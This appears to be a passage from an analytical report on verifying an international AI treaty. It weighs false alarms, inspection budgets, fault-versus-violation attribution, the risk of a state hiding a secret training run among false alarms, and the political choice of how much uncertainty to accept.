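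The verifier can match these responses to the probability that a breach is real, which depends on how often states cheat. Nobody knows how often they do. The next table uses the budget with 0.01% per check and one inspection, and counts repeated alarms about one breach as a single case.

| Stage reached | Chance the breach is real, if one occurs every 10 years | Chance if one occurs every 100 years |
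|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Still unexplained after clarification | 20% | 2% |
| Still unexplained after inspection | 82% | 32% |

A 1% chance of a breach justifies asking a question but not making an accusation. By the rule from the first section, pausing a site at a 20% chance of a breach makes sense if letting a real breach continue is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary pause. At a 2% chance, it would have to be more than 49 times as bad.

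Innocent sites lose little computing time if the verifier pauses a site only after clarification fails. If each pause lasted ten days, innocent sites would together lose about four of their 73,000 days a year. If the verifier instead paused a site after every first alarm, and the false-alarm probability were 1%, they would lose a tenth of their computing time.

Partial penalties can deter a state that commits many small breaches and keeps the evidence for each one inconclusive. Suppose each breach gains the state 1, the full penalty is a loss of 10, and the evidence never puts the chance of guilt above 40%. If governments punish only when they are nearly certain, the state can repeat the breach indefinitely. A penalty of 4, which is 40% of the full one, would make each breach unprofitable, but an innocent state facing the same evidence would also lose 4.

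Governments may hesitate to begin this process, as they have with challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. If automatic inspections replaced clarification in the budget, inspectors would visit about seven innocent sites a year at a false-alarm probability of 0.01%, and 730 at 1%. For comparison, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year.

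A treaty that limited the number of inspections would also risk using them up on false alarms. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes mathematical models, first developed for arms-reduction treaties, in which the inspector has a fixed number of visits and the inspected party can count them. At a false-alarm probability of 0.1%, false alarms would call for an average of 3.7 inspections a year. They would use up Khrushchev's offer of three inspections in 71% of years, and the American figure of seven in 8% of years. A state could then cheat for the rest of the year without fear of an inspection.

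### Fault or violation?

Cankaya uses the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of telling a fault from a violation. He argues that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but that excusing faults would weaken deterrence.

The budget supports both halves of this argument. If the verifier treated every alarm as a violation, it would make a false accusation about every 50 days, even with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per check. An agreement would be unlikely to last long under those conditions. If the verifier instead accepted "malfunction" as an explanation for half of all real breaches, the chance of a correct finding would fall from 84% to 44%. Under the deterrence condition, an 84% chance is enough to deter a state unless its gain from cheating successfully is more than five times its loss if caught. At 44%, a state would cheat even if its gain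 only equalled its loss.

The verifier can tell some of the causes apart by repeating the check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites two studies that found rates of up to 1 to 30 random hardware errors per billion hours on any one device. If each of the 200 sites had 10,000 chips, those rates would give about 18 to 530 errors a year. Only errors in work that the verifier sampled could cause an alarm, and they would almost never recur when the verifier repeated the computation.

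A mistake in the checking software would recur, so the verifier would need a second, independently written program to find it. If both programs report a mismatch, the cause may be cheating or a fault that nobody understands yet.

In the budget, even an inspection cannot settle every case, although the investigation procedure Cankaya proposes is supposed to end by attributing every anomaly to technical error or malice. A finding of a breach has an 82% chance of being right if real breaches happen once a decade, and a 32% chance if they happen once a century. Two governments could accept the same evidence and still disagree about guilt because they disagree about how often states cheat.

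### Hiding among the false alarms

A commenter on Cankaya's paper objects that catching a cheater once is enough only if an alarm means cheating. If false alarms are common, a cheater can keep its own alarms within the normal rate, and the verifier will learn to ignore them.

This would work against a verifier that looked only at the total number of alarms. With a false-alarm probability of 0.01%, the 200 sites produce on average 1.8 false alarms in 90 days, and the secret run adds on average 2.7 alarms, for a total of four or five. Even if every site complied, four or more alarms would occur in 11% of 90-day periods, so the total would be weak evidence of a violation.

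Counting alarms by site is much more informative. The site with the secret run has a 76% chance of at least two alarms in 90 days. If errors are independent, the chance that any of the 200 sites has two or more false alarms in that time is 0.8%. To avoid repeated alarms at one site, the cheater would have to keep moving the run between sites and hide the transfers.

The objection is stronger if the cheater plans ahead. Suppose a site spends a year on unusual but permitted work that triggers an alarm on 3% of days, or about 11 times. Inspectors find an innocent cause each time and come to expect one. If the forbidden run then replaces that work, the number of alarms stays about the same. If the verifier now accepts the familiar explanation for 80% of real breaches, the chance of a correct finding falls from 84% to 18%.

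The treaty could limit the number of alarms at each site, much as Visa limits fraud and disputes for each merchant. Two alarms within 90 days might lead to a focused investigation, even if the operator had a good explanation for both. An ordinary innocent site would reach that limit by chance in 0.004% of 90-day periods. Honest operators with unusual equipment or work would reach it more often, and would have to fix the cause or accept frequent investigations.

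The two governments would also need to control the limit jointly, because a state that could set its own allowance for faults could make it large enough to hide a breach. Another commenter on Cankaya's design worries that the inspected state would control much of the sampling procedure and the allowance.

### Who decides how much risk to accept?

Engineers can estimate that this monitoring would miss 16% of breaches, but they cannot decide whether 16% is acceptable. Daley calls that decision a political settlement, as it was in the test-ban talks of 1963.

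*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) offers some support from past treaties. It scores the strength of verification in 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, and the Open Skies treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over other members' territory, scored 36. Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does, but this is their interpretation, since the scores do not measure politics.

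Daley also argues that demands for certainty can reinforce themselves. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter monitoring, and this increases the fear of spying.

If the inspected state refused all inspections, the verifier would have to judge cases on the operator's explanation alone. In this budget, that would cut the average time between false findings from 55 years to less than three.

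If opponents insisted on a 95% chance of a correct finding instead of 84%, a better daily monitor would not be enough. Even if it flagged every breach, clarification and inspection would together wrongly clear about 10% of them. The verifier would have to cut wrong clearances to 1% at each of those stages and raise the daily detection probability to 3.8%.

For the inspectors, that means seeing more of the site's work. Suppose 130 of a site's 10,000 chips are secretly training, and the inspectors re-run random samples of the site's work and always recognise the forbidden work. They need about 230 samples to reduce the chance of a miss to 5%, and about 350 to reduce it to 1%. Each sample may expose something confidential. More samples also produce more false mismatches unless each check is more accurate. To clear 95% of innocent sites, the inspectors could tolerate one false mismatch in about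 4,500 checks with 230 samples, but only one in 6,900 with 350.

Even the daily checks could reveal secrets. If each check returns only a yes or no, the verifier receives 73,000 answers a year, which carry at most about 9 kilobytes of information, and far less if nearly all the answers are the same. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm, so the inspected state would want to know exactly what each test measured.

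Some improvements avoid this cycle. Cutting the time for clarification and inspection from 30 days to six raises the chance of a correct finding in time from 76% to 83% and reveals no more secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, may also help by letting an operator prove that a declared model produced an answer without revealing the model. Cankaya estimates, from published results for a fairly small model, that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day for a site with 200,000 chips. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's answers broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips, and the estimate does not cover training.

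Even with such improvements, a government will give up only so much for certainty. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, a country will give up no more for verification than it gains from mutual restraint compared with a race. If restraint is worth 30 more than a race, and monitoring would bring losses of 35 in money and exposed secrets, the country will refuse even a perfect monitor.

To slow the cycle, Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on methods of cheating, test the monitoring against them, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty. Any new demand for access would then need evidence from a test. Opponents who wanted 95%, for example, would have to point to a method of cheating that had evaded the monitoring in a test.
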